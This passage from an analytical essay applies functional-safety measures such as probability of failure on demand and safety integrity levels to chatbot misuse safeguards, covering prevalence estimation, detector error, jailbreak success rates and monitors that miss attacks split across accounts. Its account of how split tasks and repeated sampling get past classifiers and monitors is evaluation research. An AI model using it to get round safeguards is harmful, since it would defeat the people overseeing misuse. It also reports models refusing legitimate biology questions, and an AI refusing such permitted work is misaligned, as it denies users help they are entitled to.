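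Rare faults also cause failures more often in a shared service. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. In a service that carried the load of a million such installations, each of those faults would cause about 200 failures a year.

PFH can also understate the effect of an outage. At a plant, one dangerous failure typically leads to one accident and then a repair. In the running example, a one-hour outage exposes the model to 417 harmful requests. Ten such outages a year would count as ten dangerous failures, but they could produce about 4,200 harmful answers if nothing else stopped them.

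Software installed at many sites accumulates operating hours faster than a single service, because the sites run in parallel. According to Part 7 of the standard (IEC, 2000), supporting SIL 1 by PFH with 95% confidence takes 3 million hours of failure-free operation. A thousand sites running the same software reach that total in about four months. One service would need 342 years, and developers replace their models long before then. IEC allows sites to combine their records only if they run an identical version, have similar operational profiles and have an effective system for reporting failures.

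### The missing proof test

In low-demand mode, the PFD of hardware depends on how often someone tests it. *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) quotes IEC 61511's definition of a proof test as one that reveals hidden failures so that a repair can return the system to an "as new" condition, or close to it.

Restoring a classifier to its original condition would not remove a jailbreak, because the weakness was there from the start. For chatbots and similar services, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* ties reassessment to changes in the model, its filters, its instructions or the way people use it, any of which can make earlier evidence out of date.

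Outages are an exception, because a developer could proof-test for them by sending the classifier a known harmful request every minute and raising an alarm if it got through. If the classifier crashed once a month, λτ/2 would be about 10⁻⁵, not counting the time to restart it.

The closest counterpart to wear is the discovery of new jailbreak techniques. Suppose people find a new universal jailbreak every 100 days and the developer takes five days to notice and block it. The safeguard is then open about 5% of the time to anyone who knows the current technique. More frequent testing could shorten those five days, so the test interval is somewhat meaningful again. But the rate of discovery depends on how hard attackers work, and it can't be looked up in a handbook of component failure rates.

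Real demands might serve as tests, as Lundteigen and colleagues suggest for plants where demands are frequent. Jin and colleagues require a thorough inspection after each response, and they count a routine demand as a test only for the faults it could reveal. When a blowout preventer holds a drill pipe, for example, the crew does not learn whether the preventer would leak while sealing the well. Jin and colleagues do not count critical demands as tests, because a failure during one could itself be a disaster.

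Under these conditions, 10,000 demands a day would reveal a classifier outage almost at once, because the number of blocked requests would suddenly drop. They would be a much poorer test of whether someone can fool the classifier. A blocked request confirms only that the classifier catches that wording, and a missed request may leave no record to prompt a repair. Blocking crude everyday requests is also weak evidence that the classifier would stop a skilled campaign to build a biological weapon.

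### What each mode would require

To justify low-demand mode, a developer would need to specify a hazard, define what counts as one campaign, and show that no more than one campaign arrives each year. The developer would then have to measure the probability of failure on demand per campaign. High-demand and continuous mode require a count or estimate of all dangerous failures per hour across the service.

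The next table takes the laxest value that each SIL permits and compares the two measures.

| SIL | PFD limit | Failures at one demand a year | Failures at 10,000 demands a day | Failures at the PFH limit | PFD needed to meet the PFH limit at 10,000 demands a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | One in 10 years | 1,000 a day | One in 11 years | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 10⁻² | One in 100 years | 100 a day | One in 114 years | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
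| 3 | 10⁻³ | One in 1,000 years | 10 a day | One in 1,140 years | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | One in 10,000 years | 1 a day | One in 11,400 years | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

At one demand a year, PFD and PFH set nearly the same limit for a given SIL. At 10,000 demands a day, a safeguard that barely meets SIL 2 by PFD lets through almost 100 harmful answers a day, while SIL 2 by PFH allows about one every 114 years. Analog Devices makes the same point about machinery, where a SIL 1 function rated by PFD would allow an accident roughly once per shift if it faced a demand every hour. The PFD bands indicate good protection only when demands are rare, so a developer who wrongly chooses low-demand mode gets a reassuring SIL for a safeguard that fails many times a day.

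PFD can still be useful at high demand rates if engineers derive the target from the demand rate and the tolerable number of accidents, as Lundteigen and colleagues did for the flare drum. The same method gives the chatbot's target of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

A developer could also choose low-demand mode correctly and then report the wrong PFD. In the biological weapons example, the target was 0.005 per campaign, and a safeguard with a PFD of 0.005 per prompt might appear to meet it. But if each of the 500 prompts had an independent 0.005 chance of success, about 92% of campaigns would obtain at least one harmful answer. The developer could then expect a successful campaign about every five and a half years instead of one every 1,000 years.

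## Can harmful requests be counted when they are mixed with ordinary traffic?

The calculations so far use an invented prevalence of 1 harmful request in 100,000. To measure the real prevalence, a developer would have to find the harmful requests among a billion others, which is difficult for three reasons. Many requests are harmful only because of what the sender plans to do with the answer, which the text may not show. A detector's count leaves out the harmful requests it missed. And one harmful project can consist of many innocuous requests, sometimes from several accounts.

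### Intent that the text does not show

OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network that often approached American men in their forties by replying to their posts about golf. The scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and more like native English. A classifier has nothing to detect in a friendly message about golf, because honest golfers ask for help with the same kind of text. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a similar case where people seeking remote jobs under false identities had a chatbot draft cover letters and answer interview questions.

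Technical questions raise the same difficulty. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents 600 chemistry questions that could each serve legitimate research or harmful activity. Scale AI built the set with input from US government experts and tested more than 30 models on it. The models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway, and their ratings of the risk's severity matched the experts' ratings only weakly. An AI grader is therefore a poor substitute for an expert here, and even an expert cannot judge the sender's intent from the question alone.

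Suppose wording x makes up a share s(x) of all traffic, and a fraction q(x) of the requests with that wording come from people who intend harm. Then

prevalence = Σ s(x) × q(x)

where the sum runs over all wordings. The developer's logs supply s(x). For a soup recipe q(x) is practically zero, and for an openly criminal request it may be close to 1. For a dual-use chemistry question it could be one in ten or one in a million, and the logs cannot settle which, because the texts are identical. The developer would need to know something about the senders, such as where they work or what they did with the answer.

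A developer can avoid the problem by defining a demand by its content alone, as Anthropic does when it blocks exploit development for now, regardless of who asks. The requests can then be counted, but the count includes requests from honest professionals, so some of the failures counted as dangerous endanger nobody. This definition also requires a list of what to block, but *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the set of harmful intents as unknowable in advance.

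### A detector on the running example

Suppose now that the text does show which requests are harmful. The developer runs a detector with a recall of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of harmful requests, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it also flags 1 benign request in 1,000. On a day with a billion requests, the results are:

| | Harmful | Benign | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,900 | 999,990 | 1,009,890 |
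| Not flagged | 100 | 998,990,010 | 998,990,110 |
| Total | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Only about 1% of the flags are correct. If the developer reported the flagged share as the prevalence, the figure would be about 100 times too high. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases, a comparison that OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also makes.

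There is a standard correction. The flagged share is the sum of two parts, recall × prevalence and false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With the numbers in the table, this is (0.00100989 − 0.001) / (0.99 − 0.001), or 1 in 100,000, which is correct. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so even a small error in the false-positive rate makes the result badly wrong.

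| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed recall | Estimated harmful requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100% (correct) | 99% (correct) | 10,000 |
| 0.101% | 99% | −111 |
| 0.099% | 99% | 20,100 |
| 0.100% | 90% | 11,000 |

An error of 1% in the false-positive rate either doubles the estimate or moves it below zero, while a much larger error in recall changes it by only a tenth. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same imbalance at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They use this correction there when the false-positive rate is large compared with the measured prevalence.

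To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 1% of its value, with 95% confidence, the developer would need to run the detector on about 38 million benign requests. Ordinary traffic could supply these only if the developer first removed the harmful requests, which are the ones the formula is supposed to count. A sample of 38 million requests would contain about 380 harmful ones. If the developer treated the whole sample as benign, the measured false-positive rate would equal the share of requests flagged, and the formula would give a prevalence of zero.

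The false-positive rate also changes with the traffic. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) reports that two Claude models refused about a third of a set of legitimate biology questions, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. Suppose such questions make up 0.1% of the example's traffic and the detector flags a third of them. If their share rises to 0.103%, perhaps because students have exams, the detector produces another 10,000 false flags a day, equal to the number of harmful requests.

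Real monitors vary by much more than 1%. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that a monitor flagged 0.56% of sessions in an external evaluation, at a setting that corresponded to 5% on its validation data. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content, and that a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025.

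### What human review can bound

Reviewing a sample of the flagged requests works much better than subtracting an assumed error rate. If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen flagged requests and find that 98 are harmful, the developer can estimate that the detector caught about 9,900 harmful requests that day, give or take 2,000. A random sample of all traffic would need about 10 million requests to be equally precise. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the same approach, using samples of posts that Meta has already acted on.

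A sample of the requests that a detector flagged contains none of the requests it missed. By 2021, Meta's systems were finding over 97% of the hate speech the company removed before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when Meta began publishing the figure. But Meta acknowledged in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that this percentage does not show what the company misses.

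The developer therefore has to sample the unflagged requests too, and in the example only 1 in 10 million of those is harmful. Reviewers who read a random sample of a million would probably find no harmful ones. When a random sample of n requests contains none, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/n. From this sample, the developer could conclude only that the detector misses no more than about 3,000 harmful requests a day, when it actually misses 100.

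If the detector is also the safeguard, and blocks everything it flags, its PFD is one minus its recall. With 9,900 harmful requests caught and up to 3,000 missed, the PFD could be as high as 0.23, although the true value is 0.01. A million human reviews would not be enough to show that the safeguard reaches even the SIL 1 band.

Dobi and colleagues use weighted sampling to make even better use of reviewers' time. A model gives each post a risk score, and posts with higher scores and more views are more likely to be sampled. Each sampled post counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a post with a 1 in 1,000 chance stands for 1,000 posts. The scores are used only to choose posts for review, not to judge whether they break the rules, and every post has some chance of selection, so poor scores make the estimate less precise but not biased. Pinterest has run the system daily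 for more than a year, with an AI model applying the labels at less than a tenth of the cost of human review.

A chatbot developer could use the detector's own score in this way. The method works well for harmful requests that look at least slightly suspicious. But a jailbreak can make a request look entirely benign. The developer samples benign-looking requests least, so finding a single harmful one among them can add thousands to the estimate.

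Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly label 1 in 1,000 benign requests as harmful, reviewing a million unflagged requests would produce about 1,000 false positives and probably find no harmful requests. According to Meta's *Prevalence* (2025), the company may have two people label a sample and a third settle any disagreement. This helps catch careless errors, but all three may miss a well-disguised request. The upper limit of 3,000 therefore covers only requests that a reviewer would recognise as harmful, perhaps after also reading the answer.

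### One project, many accounts

In 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty targets, splitting the work into tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a test version of such an operation, in which no single account held the whole task. A standard monitor, which reads one session at a time, caught it only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

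Counting individual requests doesn't work for such projects, because reviewers could correctly label every request as harmless and still miss the crime. Brown and colleagues group similar sessions from different accounts and have a language model examine the suspicious groups. They count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests. With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of benign conversations. The best standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate.

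Real traffic would be harder to monitor. If 1 conversation in 100,000 were harmful and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the monitor would interrupt about 1,470 benign conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues also found that their method's advantage shrinks as the benign traffic grows. They rule out periodically regrouping all past conversations (citing Anthropic's Clio system) as too slow and expensive for live monitoring. But a developer who only wants a count can wait, and could have investigators check the largest suspicious groups afterwards.

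Accounts are easier to count than campaigns, but they can be a poor guide to the number of people. Six testers who attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor for two months produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could create accounts freely, so their ratio of accounts to people is probably extreme. One account can also do a great deal of harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that a single subscriber used Claude as the engineering workforce for a surveillance platform, and that two students ran groups of AI agents against about fifty organisations.

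Threat reports like these give a minimum number of campaigns but no rate, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

### What companies have measured

The newest figures come from social media. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. This measure, which Meta calls prevalence, excludes posts that Meta blocked before anyone saw them, so in functional safety terms it is closer to the hazardous event rate than to the demand rate.

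Even after Meta's years of practice, these figures depend on who does the labelling. The measured share of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit.

OpenAI has published comparable figures for ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and had another model grade the last answer in each. Per 100,000 answers, they found 110.2 with disallowed sexual content, 15.9 that complied with requests about violent crime, 11.4 that complied with requests about non-violent crime and 4.6 that supported extremism.

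The rate for violent crime alone is about 16 times the share of harmful *requests* in the running example, which was invented as 1 in 100,000. That share therefore suits a narrow and serious hazard, not everything that a company's rules forbid. But grader errors may explain part of the difference. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 acceptable answers, these errors alone would produce about 10 of the 15.9 cases per 100,000.

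These are rates of harmful answers. Each equals prevalence times PFD, so neither factor can be worked out from the rate alone. The figure for violent crime would fit a service where 1.6% of requests are harmful and the safeguards fail on 1% of them, or one where 0.03% are harmful and the safeguards fail on half.

The sample also excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, access through OpenAI's programming interface, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A careful attacker might choose any of these routes. The rates also drift over time. For the median category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this.

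OpenAI's October 2025 figures on mental health come closer to a demand rate, because they describe what users wrote. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Of the 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, 0.15% would be about a million people. For psychosis and mania, the shares were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, so the rate is seven times higher when counted by user than by message. OpenAI warned that small differences in method can greatly change such low numbers. These estimates also avoid the hardest part of counting attackers, because most people in distress are not trying to evade a classifier.

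| Service and period | Measured rate or count | Denominator | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, April–June 2026 | 0.07–0.08% nudity, 0.20–0.21% graphic violence | Content views | Hazardous events |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 0.016% help with violent crime | Answers, with exclusions | Hazardous events |
| Claude, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million banned accounts | None | Actions by the safeguard |
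| ChatGPT, October 2025 | 0.15% and 0.05% signs of suicidal intent or thoughts | Weekly users and messages | Demands |

The figure for Claude comes from Anthropic's transparency page (2026). It is about ten times the 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), but misuse did not necessarily increase tenfold. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, note that removals can rise because of more violations, more enforcement or a change in the rules. Claude also has more users than in 2024, and the newer page lists breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions among the grounds for action. Anthropic reversed 42,000 of the bans after appeals.

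Outsiders have to rely on public chat logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had newer OpenAI models regenerate the last answer. Of the predicted rates of bad answers, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in OpenAI's own traffic. That is useful for common problems, but a problem must affect about 3 answers in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of this size. WildChat's users also agreed to have their conversations published, which someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid.

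### Demand that depends on the safeguard

A refusal can make a person try again, give up or go elsewhere, so the demand rate depends partly on the safeguard itself. This differs from a relief valve, because opening the valve does not make the vessel overheat more often.

Suppose 100 people a day each want one harmful answer and stop when they get it or after 100 attempts, and every attempt has the same independent chance of success. With a PFD of 0.01, they send about 6,340 requests and 63 of them succeed. If the developer halves the PFD to 0.005, they send about 7,880 requests and 39 succeed. The demand rate rises by 24%, so the number of harmful answers falls by 38% instead of the 50% expected at a constant demand rate. If nobody ever gave up, all 100 people would eventually succeed at either PFD, and halving it would only double the number of requests.

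Strong safeguards can also reduce demand, because people who expect a refusal may not bother to ask. Some will turn to a competitor with weaker safeguards, and they may come back if the competitor strengthens them. People can also use several services for one project. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes a Russian influence operation that reportedly used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI's logs would contain only part of such a campaign.

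Bans have equally uncertain effects. A banned user may stop, open a new account or switch to another company, and the number of bans does not show which. Needless refusals can also drive away honest users. If 1,000 of a million biology questions are harmful and a third of the honest askers leave, the harmful share rises from 0.1% to 0.15% even though the number of harmful questions has not changed.

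The formula "demand rate times PFD" is correct for a past month if the developer measured both during that month. It is unreliable for predicting what a better safeguard would achieve, because the safeguard may change the demand rate. Williams and colleagues caution that a more capable model may also receive different traffic, because it may attract people for whom earlier models were useless.

### Which demand rates can be known

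| Class of harm | Can a demand be defined? | Can its rate be estimated? |
|---|---|---|
| Known images of child abuse | Yes, by comparing files | Yes, by direct count |
| Sexual content, hate speech, graphic violence | Yes, by a written policy | Yes, by sampling, if common enough |
| Suicidal distress | Roughly, because signs can be implicit | Roughly, per user or per message |
| Open requests for help with biological weapons | Yes | Only an upper limit |
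| Dual-use questions in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity | Only if intent is ignored | The number of questions, but not the share with harmful intent |
| Fraud, influence operations and split projects | Only as campaigns | Only a lower limit, from investigations |

Among harmful requests, uploads of known child abuse images come closest to something that can be measured directly, like temperature. Software compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with a list of fingerprints of known images, and the sender's intent hardly matters. Of the 15,079 child safety reports that Anthropic filed in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from such matches. Newly made images aren't on the list, so finding them requires a classifier, which can miss abusive images or flag harmless ones.

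For dual-use questions, we cannot define a demand rate in the strict sense from the text of requests or estimate one from the logs. Verifying users' identities could change that for some services. A company that gives a cyber model only to approved organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, at least knows who is asking, although approved users can still lie about their purpose or lose control of their accounts.

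Openly worded requests for help with biological weapons are easy to define but too rare to count. In the earlier invented example, the service received one campaign of 500 prompts every five years, or 1 request in 3.65 billion. To show by random sampling that the true share is no higher, reviewers would have to read about 11 billion requests, as many as the service receives in eleven days, without finding a harmful one. A developer who wanted to claim low-demand mode for this hazard would therefore need evidence from outside the logs, such as police or intelligence estimates of how many people are trying to build such weapons.

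## What do published jailbreak success rates measure?

Attack success rates are the published figures that most resemble a probability of failure on demand. In November 2026, for example, 4,508 people attacked 26 AI models in a contest held by the testing company Gray Swan, and 2.8% of their attempts succeeded. A rate like this depends on who grades the answers, what counts as an attempt, how many attempts each attacker gets, and which requests and attacks the testers include.

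### Who grades the answers

Testers usually collect more answers than people can read, so a program decides which ones are harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three such graders, using eight known attacks on three small models with the same 50 harmful requests each time. The simplest grader counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the listed refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a larger language model instructed to check whether the answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

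One attack had a success rate of 96.0% when graded by the phrase list, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the language model. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only repeated the request back. Such answers contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help an attacker. No grader was always the strictest, since a different attack scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model.

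Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of grading errors. If α is the true share of attacks that succeed, then on average

measured rate = true-positive rate × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

This is the same equation as for detectors of harmful requests, except that recall is now called the true-positive rate. As before, false positives distort the result most when what is being measured is rare. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1 attack in 1,000, and the grader recognises 95% of harmful answers but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The measured failure rate is then about 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate. Testers who want to show a very low failure rate therefore need people to check the attacks that the grader marks as successful.

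The industry consortium MLCommons checked its grader against human labels and found that it missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). In the benchmark, however, the grader counted only 18.65% of the answers to attacks as unsafe. If it had flagged 37.9% of the safe answers there too, the measured rate would have been at least 37.9%, even with no successful attacks. The grader must therefore have flagged a smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the human-labelled set, but the published figures do not show how much smaller. The error rates therefore cannot be used to correct the 18.65%, and MLCommons warns against treating its rates as precise.

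### What counts as an attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 157,308 breaks (successful attacks) in 5.7 million attempts for the contest of 16–27 November, and counts each message from a participant as an attempt. These totals appear to cover only that contest, since Gray Swan gives separate figures for all 19 of its contests since September 2024 (147 models and 8.5 million conversations).

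Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 achieved at least one break, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The average participant sent about 1,260 messages. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 26% of participants did. Many probably gave up after a few messages, and some were surely much more skilled than others. The 2.8% success rate therefore reflects who took part as well as how strong the safeguards were.

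Another Gray Swan contest produced 4,389 successes in 64,844 submissions, a rate of 6.8%. The models gave 606,345 replies during the contest, so the rate per reply was 0.7%. An attack had to work in several test cases to count as a success. If one had been enough, both rates would have been at least as high.

In Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the success rate depends even more on the unit counted. These classifiers, introduced in early 2025, screen messages and answers using written rules about what is allowed. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, they reduced the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. That is a success rate of 1.2% per participant, or about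 one per 75,000 chats, since participants held roughly 300,000.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a second version of the classifiers that uses less compute. Its testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or about 5 in a million. This rate counts only serious weaknesses that people found, while the earlier 4.4% counts every machine-written prompt that worked, so the two are not comparable.

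### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial, where doctors study a sample of patients to learn about future ones. Similarly, testers should specify which attack goals their test represents, what counts as success and what the attacker is allowed to do. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that are worth comparing and estimate them accurately, conditions the paper calls conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

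Studies often fail the first condition by giving the attacks they compare different numbers of attempts. In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But they collected 392 answers to each request with their own attack and kept the best, while they collected only one with the older attack. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

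They also tested repetition without any jailbreak. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which also allowed about 50 tries, found that the best one had an 88% success rate on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap is only approximate, but repetition could account for much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

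Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when both could collect the same number of answers per request. The first attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could collect up to 25 answers and the second only one, but 50 points lower when both could collect five. The researchers had also simplified how the first attack searched for a working prompt, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

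The second condition can fail even when every model faces the same test and the same grader. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where attacks on two models succeed exactly half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of each model's answers. It makes different kinds of mistakes on the two:

| | True success rate | Harmful answers recognised | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Measured rate |
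|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Model B looks 14 points worse even though the two models are equally safe. The paper therefore recommends that testers report a grader's errors separately for each model and each kind of attack.

### Which requests and attacks go into the test

Some of the requests used to test jailbreaks may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests from the comparison of 17 jailbreaks and found some that ask for nothing forbidden, such as tips for using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. When a model answers the others, the measured success rate rises even though the model hasn't failed.

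MLCommons chose its requests more carefully, but the choice still affects the result. Its benchmark tests eight models with downloadable weights on 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Each model received every request both plainly worded and disguised by known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones, and MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

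To find these requests, MLCommons started with about 12,000 and kept those that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely. It then favoured those that most of the models had handled safely, and human reviewers made the final selection. This is a sensible way to find requests where an attack could make a difference, but it excludes requests that every model refuses, so 11.08% is not the share of harmful requests in general that these models would answer. MLCommons also tuned each attack on trial models and kept the settings that worked best.

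The gap varied widely by type of harm. Under attack, unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm. The low starting figures are based on few unsafe answers. Eight models each answered 24 requests, so 1.56% is three answers out of 192. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. MLCommons could not tell whether they recognised the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or answered in a form that the grader misread.

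*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December. The index has a narrower scope. It covers 56 models and only harms that almost everyone condemns, leaving out areas such as bias and privacy where the right answer depends on judgement or context. It combines four public tests with a new one that uses common attack techniques. Artificial Analysis tests companies' closed models through their own services, but runs open-weight models without any safety classifiers, as someone who downloaded the model could. The index therefore compares what an attacker can get from each model, and the results may include the effect of a classifier for closed models but not for open-weight ones.

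The index also counts spurious trips. Its score is an average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals. This stops a model from getting the top score by refusing everything, but readers can't recover a PFD from the score alone. For example, if refusals counted double, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 81% of harmless ones would score 93. A model that achieved 93% on both would get the same score but fail on seven times as many harmful requests.

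### The rates against the SIL table

Gray Swan also runs its own tests of new models, using private sets of attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. It reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The next table compares these and the earlier results with the PFD bands for low-demand mode, as if each rate were a PFD.

| Test | Success rate | Unit | Matching PFD band |
|---|---|---|---|
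| Constitutional Classifiers, second version | 0.0005% | Attempt | Below the SIL 4 band |
| Gray Swan contest, GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.3% | Message | SIL 2 |
| Gray Swan test, GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% chemical, 2.9% biological | Attempt | SIL 1 |
| Gray Swan contest, all models | 2.8% | Message | SIL 1 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, first version | 4.4% | Machine-written prompt | SIL 1 |
| Gray Swan test, Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% chemical, 6.2% biological | Attempt | SIL 1 |
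| Gray Swan contest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 11.4% | Message | None |
| MLCommons, eight models under attack | 18.65% | Answer | None |
| Gray Swan contest, all models | 26% | Participant | None |

The November contest's success rate falls in the SIL 1 band or in none, depending on whether it is counted per message or per participant. Even with an agreed unit, the published rates would not be PFDs. A chatbot's PFD is the sum of p(x) × f(x), where p(x) is the real mix of harmful requests, but a test uses the testers' own mix of attacks instead.

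Suppose a safeguard fails on 2.8% of contest attacks but only 0.1% of crude requests. If 95% of real harmful requests are crude and the rest resemble contest attacks, the PFD is about 0.0024, in the SIL 2 band. Now suppose that 80% are crude and 20% copy an online forum jailbreak that works half the time. The PFD is then about 0.10, just above the upper limit for SIL 1. The PFDs differ by a factor of 43, although the safeguard and its contest result are the same in both cases.

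Contest attacks could be harder or easier to stop than real demands. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes, which attracts skilled people, and outside a contest a company might ban a user long before the thousandth hostile message. But contest attacks could be easier to stop because they include a lot of trial and error, whereas a criminal can start with a jailbreak that someone else has already found. A determined group could also work for months, while the November contest lasted 12 days. Telling which effect is larger would require a sample of real harmful requests.

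Similar rates can also refer to different hazards. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports 1.8 million attacks on agents that used 22 models. Over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%, which is close to the 2.8% of the November contest. But these attacks were prompt injections, which plant instructions to make an AI agent break its operator's rules. Asking a chatbot for help with a weapon is a different kind of demand, so the two rates would belong to separate safety functions.

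In the running example of 10,000 harmful requests a day, a PFD of 2.8% would mean 280 harmful answers a day. The contest's range of 0.3% to 11.4% would mean 30 to 1,140. These forecasts apply only to a service whose harmful requests come from people like Gray Swan's contestants.

### Two proposals to replace the single rate

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, want researchers to report results for every version of an attack that they tried. Most attacks have adjustable settings, and papers often publish only the best result. The proposal adds two measures:

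variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

union coverage = share of requests that at least one version of the attack gets past the safeguards

The paper tested one attack in 36 versions on small models, with 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Best version | Mean of all versions | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
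| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The best rate overstates how well a typical version works and understates how many requests are vulnerable to at least one version. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal accept the objection that attackers care about the best rate, but reply that attackers can also try several versions in turn.

None of these columns is a PFD. The mean treats all 36 versions as equally common, although real attackers would abandon those that never work. Union coverage describes an attacker who tries every version, so its unit is closer to a campaign than to a prompt. The proposal does show what information is missing, which is how often attackers use each version. Anyone who knew those frequencies could calculate a weighted average from the full results.

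Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, propose looking at the answers a model could have given. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness, so a request that it refuses now may succeed later. The paper defines harmful reachability as the total probability of all harmful answers to a given prompt:

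H(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over all harmful answers y

For a safeguard that consists only of the model's own refusals, this is f(x), the chance of failure on wording x.

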